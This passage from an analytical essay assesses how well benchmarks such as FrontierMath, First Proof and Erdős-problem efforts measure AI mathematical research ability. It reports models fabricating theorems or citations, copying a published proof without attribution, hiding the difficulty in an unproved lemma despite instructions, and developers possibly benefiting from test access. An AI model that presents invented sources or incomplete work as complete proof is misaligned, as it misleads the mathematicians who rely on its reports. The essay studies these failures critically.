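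Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. His colleague Elliot Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out set. Epoch AI was still preparing that set when OpenAI made its announcement, so the set could not yet be used to check the score.

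Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that Gary Marcus used those words to describe the presentation of o3. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the questions directly or indirectly, for example on variations of them. OpenAI had not answered a similar question from Meyer by 21 January. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

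McAleese's statement covers more than the verbal agreement did, though outsiders could not check either assurance. The difference matters because a company can benefit from test questions without training on them, by trying several versions of a model and developing the one that scores best.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched this one. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power for its higher score. OpenAI had also probably used an earlier set of 180 questions, while Epoch AI used 290. The model had changed as well. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes OpenAI's Wenda Zhou as saying that the company had made the released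 version cheaper to run and more useful in general.

The gap is poor evidence that o3 had memorised answers. Extra computing power is a plausible explanation for it, and reciting a memorised answer takes little computing power. The smaller o3-mini also scored higher in OpenAI's test than in Epoch AI's, where it scored 11%. To explain the difference, Glazer describes the reasoning from OpenAI's run in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* as extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes and changing course. But the April test cannot rule out memorisation in the December result, because it used a different model.

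### Questions OpenAI could see and questions it could not

A model that has memorised solutions should do better on the questions its developer had than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three OpenAI models. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count questions solved in at least one of two runs. The other figures come from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

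| Model | Questions | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, where OpenAI had neither the held-out questions nor their solutions, all three models did better on the held-out part. Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse, so the held-out questions may be easier. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a modest benefit from access. Running the same comparison on models from companies without access would help to test this, because any gap in their scores would be due to difficulty or chance.

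For Tiers 1–3, the gap is ten points in the opposite direction, as would be expected if the solutions had leaked into training. Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps is statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out questions in these tiers, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so a true gap of 20 points in the same direction would also fit the data. The held-out questions are also a weaker test here, because OpenAI had the statements of all the questions in these tiers and could have worked out solutions itself.

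Even a precise comparison would detect only a benefit from having seen particular questions. If a developer studied the questions it had and then trained its model on similar mathematics, the model's scores would rise on both those questions and the held-out ones. Epoch AI also has to send each question to the developer's computers to test a model, so the held-out questions stay secret only if developers don't collect them from records of the tests. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it set the app not to store the conversations or use them for training.

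A high score from a company without OpenAI's access is better evidence that a model can score well without it. Google's AI co-mathematician, a harness for mathematical research, solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 questions, more than GPT-5.4 Pro's 18. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff entered the questions and collected the answers themselves, and that the developers saw neither the questions nor the work in progress. The system could call its models without limit, so its score is not directly comparable with the others.

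### How models reach their answers

A familiar technique can solve an entirely new question. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini's full reasoning, supplied by OpenAI, on 29 attempts at FrontierMath questions. Thirteen of the attempts ended in a correct answer. The mathematicians found the model extremely knowledgeable. On about two-thirds of the attempts, they gave it at least 3 out of 5 for bringing in relevant known results, and it could often do this even when a question's author had disguised which techniques were needed.

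They were less impressed by how it used that knowledge. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read a great deal without absorbing it deeply. Another noticed that it had a few favourite ideas and made no real progress once they ran out. In one case, it spotted a pattern and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove that the pattern always held. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct attempts.

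Google's Deep Think did something similar on a version of one of the public samples. The question describes a rule for rearranging a list, called the stack-sorting map, and involves counting the places where a number comes just before a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that the model sometimes recalled the necessary formula from the literature, although it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula instead, it succeeded only by working out the answer for small cases and extrapolating. Epoch AI designs the private questions to resist this, but doesn't always succeed. The mathematician Jay Pantone said that GPT-5.2 Pro's valid solutions to two of his questions used numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

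Shortcuts do not always work. The contributor who wrote another Tier 4 question thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had to attempt the proof in his own research, and the truth turned out to be more subtle. Shortcuts also do not explain every success. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a question by Joel Hass, Hass suggested a harder formulation of the same problem, and the model solved that too.

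Epoch AI also asked the people who wrote the Tier 1–3 questions to rate how much background knowledge, precision and creativity each one needed. Deep Think did somewhat worse on questions rated higher for background knowledge (a correlation of −0.22 between rating and success) or precision (−0.24). The correlation for creativity was only −0.09, which could be chance. Epoch AI concluded that Deep Think had improved mainly in background knowledge and accuracy of calculation.

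These ratings record what the author thought a question needed, and a solver who knows the right result may need less creativity than the author did. One contributor believed that a formula behind his question appeared nowhere in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 question that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that the question's author didn't know about and that let the model skip much of the work. The familiar-technique reply is therefore often right about FrontierMath.

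### Rising scores and faulty questions

In October 2025, the best score on a single run of Tiers 1–3 was 29%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted every question that any model had ever solved, which came to 57%. It estimated that this total would level off below 70% with repeated runs of the same models. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% in a single run, and by September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had predicted 32% by the end of 2026.

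A score of 94% is well above the estimated ceiling for the 2025 models, so the newer models probably solved questions that the earlier ones could not. But some of the rise came from corrections to the benchmark. At its launch, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one question in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the questions. The following month it corrected 135 questions and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

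Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly similar. When the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, so many earlier scores were too low. The errors also weaken the held-out comparison, which used the uncorrected questions, because one set of questions may have contained more faulty ones than the other. Secrecy probably made the errors harder to find, since few mathematicians could see the questions.

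### What a final answer can establish

A correct answer to a held-out question is strong evidence that the model did not simply recall that question's solution. Secrecy protects much less against near-duplicates, because excluding them depends on how well the author and reviewers know the literature, and they can miss something important, as the 2011 preprint shows.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this kind may not test reasoning at all, since pattern-matching and shortcuts can also produce correct answers. The objection is too strong if it means that a correct answer involves no mathematics, because a model must at least connect a condition about curves with the Chebyshev polynomials to solve the sample question. But the answer doesn't show whether the model could prove that its polynomial is the only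 one, and in research an unproved pattern is still a conjecture. Tests that require proofs, such as First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős, give no credit for a correct guess alone.

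## Unpublished proofs refereed by experts

The First Proof project asks models for whole proofs, and mathematicians read them. Most of its problems are lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem. Each problem comes from a mathematician who encountered it in current research and proved it but has never posted the proof. If the mathematician kept that proof private, a model can't have learned it in training. The organisers also know that a fairly short proof exists for each problem.

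### The first batch

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions, with their own answers encrypted. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, explain that they kept each answer to about five pages or less because AI systems at the time could not handle much more. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, and kept only those for which the models found no earlier answer. Anyone then had about a week to work on the questions, with any AI system and full web access.

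Together, the models solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Public models got only two right in the organisers' own tests, The Sociable reports. OpenAI put forward six solutions from an internal model, at least one of them doubtful. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, and that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

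The organisers did not grade the answers formally. Some were almost impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how much a mathematician had guided the model. One competing team's model, which had web access, found a very recent write-up that claimed to prove almost exactly what the model needed. The team suspected that a rival had posted it, and told the model not to use any references from 2026.

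### How the second batch worked

The organisers changed most of this for the second batch, which ran between March and June 2026. They asked mathematicians in many fields for problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors could not do paid work for AI companies from March to September. They also wrote statements in advance about how new their argument was and how long it had taken.

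Gilbert writes in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate questions. Contributors tried theirs on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, through a service that kept no record of the conversations. The organisers discarded two problems at this stage because a model had immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model had found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems the organisers eventually used. The screening removed some of the easiest cases, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model would succeed on an ordinary lemma.

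Four systems took part. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were university harnesses. ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only systems built on public models could enter, which excluded Google's Aletheia (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). The organisers ran every system themselves for up to 24 hours, and nobody could help a system once its run had started.

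Thirty expert referees then read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. They did not know which system had written which proof. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referees would trust a specialist to fix it without having to check the correction. A comprehensible and correct proof passed however bad its writing or citations were.

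Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The table gives the decisions published in *First Proof Second Batch*.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
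| 3. Discrete probability | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Random processes | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor revisions | Flawless | Minor revisions |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major revisions | Reject | Reject |
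| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major revisions | Reject | Major revisions | Reject |

Between them, the systems produced passing proofs for seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil solved six, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five each, and Momus one, so 17 of the 39 submissions passed. To get all seven proofs, a mathematician would have had to run several systems and pick out the correct answers. The wrong ones were often hard to spot, because the systems tended to spell out routine steps in detail and rush through difficult ones. Sometimes they justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain it.

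ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. This is presumably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system with "six or seven". Momus also had technical faults during its run, so its score may understate what it can do.

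A solution could also pass without being complete. Problem 3 concerns a list of weights that add up to 1. Each weight is counted with probability p, independently of the others, and the task is to find every p for which the counted weights total at least p with probability at least p. ProofCouncil showed that this condition fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds when p is 1/k for any whole number k, or 2/k for k of at least 6. The referees thought the result for 2/k was new. The contributors had instead used a link to a famous conjecture about sums to show that the condition holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither solution covers every p between 10⁻⁴⁶ and 1/3.

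### Problem 2: a Möbius band

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and glued end to end. If the strip is too short for its width, making one is impossible without stretching the paper or making it pass through itself. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved, in a paper published in 2025, that the length must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times the width, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years.

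For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a strip divided into triangles whose corners lie on its two long edges. Each triangle may change shape, but its side along the edge of the strip must get shorter and its other two sides must get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit.

Schwartz's own solution starts by finding two straight segments across the strip that end up in one plane at right angles, forming a T. The edges of the strip must be long enough to join the ends of this T, and plane geometry then gives the limit of √3. The solver must also show that strips slightly longer than the limit will work.

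ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved the problem by translating Schwartz's earlier proof to the new setting. Several of their solutions used Schwartz's terms, such as "T-patterns", and even the labels B, T, D and H. ProofCouncil followed parts of Schwartz's paper line by line without citing it. The UCLA harness did not cite it either, though it cited two much older papers on the subject. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for the second half of its solution, although the first half followed it closely. The solutions passed because the mathematics was correct, but the organisers write that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

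This is very close to a near-duplicate, though the new problem still required some work. Schwartz had worded it so that nobody could simply quote the published theorem, and Momus failed because it tried to. The theorem is about paper, whose lengths stay fixed, while the lengths of the triangles in the new problem do not. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to adapt it fairly quickly, but thought that someone who didn't know it might need years. In the second half, ProofCouncil also contributed a six-triangle construction that surprised the referees.

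The models may have picked up the reused labels from the paper in training or from a copy fetched during the run, since the systems could retrieve some papers. In either case, keeping the contributor's new proof secret offered little protection, because the main idea was already in print.

The referees had similar suspicions about problem 1. The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it with arguments close to a technique published by the logician Dan Turetsky, whom neither cited. One referee pointed out that an expert who knew this work could have solved the problem in a few hours. The contributors, using a different idea, had taken several days.

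### Problem 5: a randomly shaken string

Problem 5 is the strongest evidence in the batch that a system did more than adapt a published proof. It describes something like a string held at both ends. The string tends to smooth itself out, random noise shakes it at every point, and it gets an infinitely concentrated upward push wherever its height is exactly zero. The question is whether more than one probability distribution over the string's shapes can stay the same over time.

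For a gentler push, standard methods show that there is at most one. One such method uses Girsanov's theorem, which relates the probabilities of a random process with a push to those of the same process without it. In the contributors' advance statement, Jonathan Mattingly of Duke University said that the push in this problem was too irregular for these methods. The contributors instead proved that strings with different starting shapes come to behave alike in the long run, which took four to five weeks and required people from two specialities.

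ProofCouncil first proved that the push has only a small total effect by dividing time into carefully chosen steps and adding up the effects with a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma. This bound made an argument from Girsanov's theorem work after all. The argument shows that at any later time, a set of shapes that has probability zero for a string without the push also has probability zero for a string with it. This intermediate result is somewhat stronger than the contributors' own, because it holds at a definite time and not just in the long run. The answer then follows from classical arguments.

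All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and the organisers report that its approach was new and impressed them. In the terms of the roses example, it combines known techniques in a new way. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently. A specialist could reasonably call every technique in the proof familiar, but the contributors, who knew the problem best, had set aside one that ProofCouncil used.

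ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working alone, failed on the same problem. It cited a theorem as if the result covered every starting shape, but the theorem allows exceptions, and those were the whole difficulty. ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313 and ChatGPT's $11, so the harness or the extra compute evidently mattered. A single run of each can't show how often either would succeed.

### Problem 4: boxes in four dimensions

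No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which came from Larry Guth of MIT. It concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that send the boundary to the boundary. The maps may stretch lengths but must never increase the area of any surface. Guth asked for a proof that if the first box is much thinner than the second in its shortest direction, it must be large in some other way. The proof had to show that, up to a constant factor, either the first box's largest face has a greater area than the second's, or its volume exceeds a certain product of the second box's side lengths that is at least the second box's volume.

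The main idea in Guth's proof is to take a slice of the second box and remove from the first box everything that the map sends to that slice. The topology of what remains limits how small the removed part can be, which leads to the required bounds. Guth had found the argument years earlier as a postdoctoral researcher, after spending a third of his time on it for about two weeks.

ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas but not the most original one, and reported clearly that its solution was incomplete. The attempt cost $951, more than its attempt at any other problem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem that was practically the same as the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the answer from it. Momus began with two false inequalities.

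The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. All four systems solved problem 7, which had taken its contributors a few hours, but two also solved problem 6, which had taken two mathematicians four or five months in all. Problem 6 is about a regular grid of points built from a branching network, and the solver must show that one of the grid's basic points is not the sum of two others that make an angle of at most 90 degrees. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof cost $11 and followed the same general strategy as the contributors' unpublished proof.

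王 reports another explanation from Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers. She suggests that the subjects of the unsolved problems and the ideas in their proofs were further from the published literature, and that the problems may not have been harder. Problems 2 and 4 fit this well, but Problem 6 fits less well because its contributors thought their argument rather novel and knew of only one closely related paper, which used a very different argument. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team saw two kinds of failure. On some problems the models missed one clever idea that the human solution needed, and on others they chose the right approach but could not complete the details.

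### The third batch

The third batch came in October 2026, with ten new problems and proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong answer could earn a negative score, so that submitting nothing would be better than submitting an unsound proof. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that the scale ran from −1 to 1, and that a submission counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5.

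| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and four others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil missed only the problem on geodesic boundaries, which only GPT-6 Astra solved. GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's in June. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's increase seems to include the problem on which OpenAI's service had failed. The new problems may also have been easier or harder than the old ones, so the increases do not measure progress precisely.

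Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted nothing on some problems, which the new scoring encouraged, so a score of three does not mean seven wrong proofs. Humanize's low score is harder to explain this way, because every one of its proofs contained major errors. Yet its model, Kimi K3, had solved formal-language versions of all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. Full marks at an olympiad are therefore weak evidence that a model can prove research lemmas.

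Citations improved between June and October. In June, the referees found attribution problems in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten submissions. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. When a proof does not name its sources, the referees have to work out which parts are new. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

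### Limits of the test

Ten problems are too few for a precise score. If a system solves seven out of ten, its long-run success rate on similar problems could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. After the second batch, Adamczewski and Bloom also suspected that the problems might be too easy for current systems, and the October results support that suspicion.

The organisers can't simply reuse the problems, because they publish the solutions. In September, Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness on the second batch, with web search turned off. The harness reported complete proofs for nine of the problems, including problem 4, but the judge was a separate session of the same model that had written the proofs. The human solutions had also been public since June. Turning off web search stopped the model from looking them up, but only a training cutoff before their release would show that it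 had not learned them in training.

The proofs are short, and people have already done part of the work by stating the problems in full. Abouzaid and colleagues stress that much of mathematical research lies in finding the right question and the concepts needed to answer it, which First Proof does not test. Some of its problems also begin with "Prove that", so the solver knows the claim is true. On two problems that left the answer open, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer.

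A further concern is that First Proof, which had no funding for its first batch, has since accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had systems in the third batch. For the second batch, First Proof spent the money on creating problems and grading solutions, including modest research funding for each referee, and paid none of it to the editors or directors. The referees did not know whose proofs they were reading. First Proof published their reports along with the proofs and the systems' logs, so outsiders can check the grading, though few have the expertise.

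## Open problems attempted in bulk

Each First Proof problem has a proof that its contributor kept private, but a truly open problem has no known proof, so a model cannot have learned one and nobody can leak one. An episode in October 2025 showed how easily a problem can be mistaken for open.

On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the *Sparks* paper and since moved to OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation",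 according to Futurism's *Do the Math*, because GPT-5 had only found existing work that solved them. Weil deleted his post.

### What "open" means on Bloom's site

In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney explain that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. A problem can be listed as open even if no one has tried hard to solve it. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were listed as open.

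A paper can settle one of Erdős's questions without mentioning Erdős. Problem 707 is an extreme case, since Feng and colleagues note that Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. To find such a paper, the searcher has to recognise the answer to one question in a text about another. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, therefore undersold GPT-5's search by writing that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. The search also turned up partial results on ten further problems. In a later post quoted by Marcus, Bubeck said that this kind of help with existing knowledge was what had excited him. Finding published results, however, is not evidence that GPT-5 could solve a problem whose answer was missing from the literature.

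### Problems 728, 397 and 281

In January 2026, users of Bloom's site agreed for the first time that AI had fully solved an Erdős problem on its own. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the case. The problem is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the problem's wording was vague, and the users decided that Barreto's version was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to the version they had agreed on, and Aristotle produced a formal proof on 6 January. It shows that the gap can be about any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. A user called KoishiChan,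 who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none.

The proof relies on Kummer's theorem, by which a prime p divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, there are 252 ways to choose 5 things from 10. In base 3, 5 is written 12, and the sum 12 + 12 = 101 has two carries, so 3 divides 252 exactly twice.

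GPT-5.2 Pro's argument sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. It then requires an m that produces many carries in every prime base up to 2k and is followed by k numbers, none of which is divisible by an unusually high power of any of those primes. The digits of a randomly chosen m behave much like dice rolls, and a counting argument shows that unsuitable values of m are too rare to fill the range from M to 2M when M is large.

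The solution to problem 728 was new, but Carl Pomerance had used the same theorem and the same idea about random digits in a 2015 paper, for a fixed k rather than one that grows with m. When the site's users asked about the new proof, Pomerance replied that modifying the 2015 argument should give a similar result, and soon wrote up the modified argument. AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401 within a week, and small changes to the proof of 728 would solve both. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes 728 as open but minor.

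Problem 397, the one that resembles a question from a Chinese olympiad selection test, did not survive a search of the literature. It uses the same numbers as Kummer's theorem, which are called central binomial coefficients. The coefficient for 3 is 20, because there are 20 ways to choose 3 things from 6. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of different central binomial coefficients equal. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia found infinitely many. For every k from 3 upwards, the coefficients for

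k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2

have the same product as those for

k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1.

When k = 3, the central binomial coefficients for 3, 4 and 50 have the same product as those for 2, 6 and 49. This is because the coefficient for 50 is 3.96 times the one for 49, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 equals 6 × 924. School algebra is enough to check the general case. Feng and colleagues mention that someone on an olympiad forum had called the Chinese version "too easy".

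An earlier solution to problem 281 was also found after an AI solution had been announced as new, but the two arguments were different, and Feng and colleagues still include 281 among their novel results. A model could have reproduced the answer to 397 if its training data contained a copy, but it could not have taken its argument for 281 from the published solution.

### Seven hundred problems and thirteen answers

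These cases came to attention because a model had succeeded, but Feng and colleagues also counted the failures. In the first week or so of December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier judged potentially correct | 212 |
| Of these, ambiguous | 12 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
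| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

More than two-thirds of the answers that people could grade were wrong, even though they had passed the verifier. Correctness was also sometimes hard to judge. Four of five mathematicians accepted the original answer to problem 1051, but the fifth thought its appeal to "standard comparison theorems" was too loose. They never agreed, and the paper uses the answer from another run.

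Checking whether a correct answer was new and addressed the intended question took the longest. Aletheia had not been given the site's definitions, so it often chose a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term. It also solved Problem 75 as Erdős had printed it, but Erdős's own wording turned out to be flawed.

The 13 remaining answers fall into four groups. Aletheia fully solved two problems and solved part of two others, and no earlier solution was known for any of the four. For five more, it pointed to a solution that was already in the literature. For the last four, it produced a solution and people later found an earlier one. The paper originally counted five new solutions and eight old ones, but after its release Feng and colleagues reclassified problem 935 from new to old, which made the count four and nine.

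Problem 935 was moved because Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia had used the same construction as a comment he had posted on the site on 20 November 2025, under a different problem. Aletheia therefore lost its claim to priority, but the comment could not have been its source. The comment was too recent to be in the base model's training data, and the logs show that Aletheia did not open the page. However, Feng and colleagues say that experts know the argument well and that it is at the level of an exercise for graduate students.

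Problem 1089, the opposite case, asks how many points in a space of many dimensions guarantee a given number of different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia never opened that paper, but its reasoning mentioned the sequel many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of the "subconscious plagiarism" that they could not rule out for problem 397. Nobody can settle the matter by reading the model's logs, because knowledge stored in the weights leaves no record of where it came from.

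The partial solution to problem 654 shows roughly how difficult the new results were. Erdős asked whether, given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one of them must be at nearly n different distances from the others. Aletheia put half the points on the horizontal axis, at distances from the centre that were powers of 2, and half on the vertical axis, at powers of 3. Each distance appears on both sides of the centre.

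Any circle through four of these points would pass through two on each axis. By the intersecting chords theorem, a power of 2 would then equal a power of 3, which is impossible for the powers used. The points on each axis form pairs that are equidistant from any point on the other axis, so no point can be at more than about three-quarters of n different distances from the rest. The construction is neat and elementary. Erdős had said that the question was perhaps too optimistic, and elsewhere had asked a version that also forbids three points on a line, which Aletheia answered incorrectly.

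Feng and colleagues' experts thought none of the four new results would make a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues attribute the problems' open status to "obscurity rather than difficulty". They say mathematicians very rarely publish a result and then find it in the older literature. They suggest this happens so often with AI solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions are too simple to have attracted notice when people found them.

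*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions found in the literature and that nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open, so 13 out of 700 should not be treated as a success rate. The four new results are about 0.6% of the problems, and Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

Terence Tao started a community wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In the February 2026 update to their paper, Feng and colleagues counted eight complete and two partial solutions, from any system, that were autonomous and apparently new. Such tallies grow as people report successes, so they can't show how often models fail. *From Solvers to Research* describes the wiki as a register of varied activity, in contrast to First Proof's fixed set of problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists preprints that claim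 AI-assisted progress on open problems, many of them from Bloom's site. It warns that the list is not a definitive count of problems solved.

### Formal proofs for 353 statements

People don't need to check each step of a Lean proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes running another Google DeepMind agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers and researchers had by then written in Lean. The agent proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the other 344. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

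One of the nine results concerns Problem 125, which had been open since 1996. It involves two sets: the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and the numbers whose base-4 form does. The problem asks whether the sums of one number from each set make up a positive share of all whole numbers. Both sets have large gaps, and some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4. The agent used these near-matches to line up the gaps and proved that the sums' lower density, the lower limit of their share, is zero.

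Lean cannot check whether a statement captures what Erdős meant. The original wording of problem 125 referred only to "density", which has several technical meanings. After the agent solved the problem under one of them, the wording was changed to specify "lower density", and the agent then solved that version too. Adamczewski and Bloom later checked the nine results, which came from seven problems, and found that only four of the problems were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depended on the interpretation of "density", and the other two remained open because the agent had proved only some parts or a variant.

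Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. The agent frequently moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a single unproved lemma that was just the problem slightly reworded, even when told not to. It also relied on supposedly published theorems that did not exist. A hurried reader might miss either flaw in an ordinary written proof, but Lean rejects both.

### FrontierMath Erdős

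Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid obscure problems. Bloom had previously criticised the use of his site as a benchmark, because its problems vary hugely in difficulty and many of those that AI solved had been forgotten. He makes an exception for three famous ones: 146, 183 and 90 (the unit distance conjecture). For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on the site, choosing those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

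Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models could not use the internet, but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, problems 74 and 126. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 resolved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 during this run, but the researchers did not count it because the attempt cost $405. The harness had underestimated the model's spending because OpenAI had not yet published its prices.

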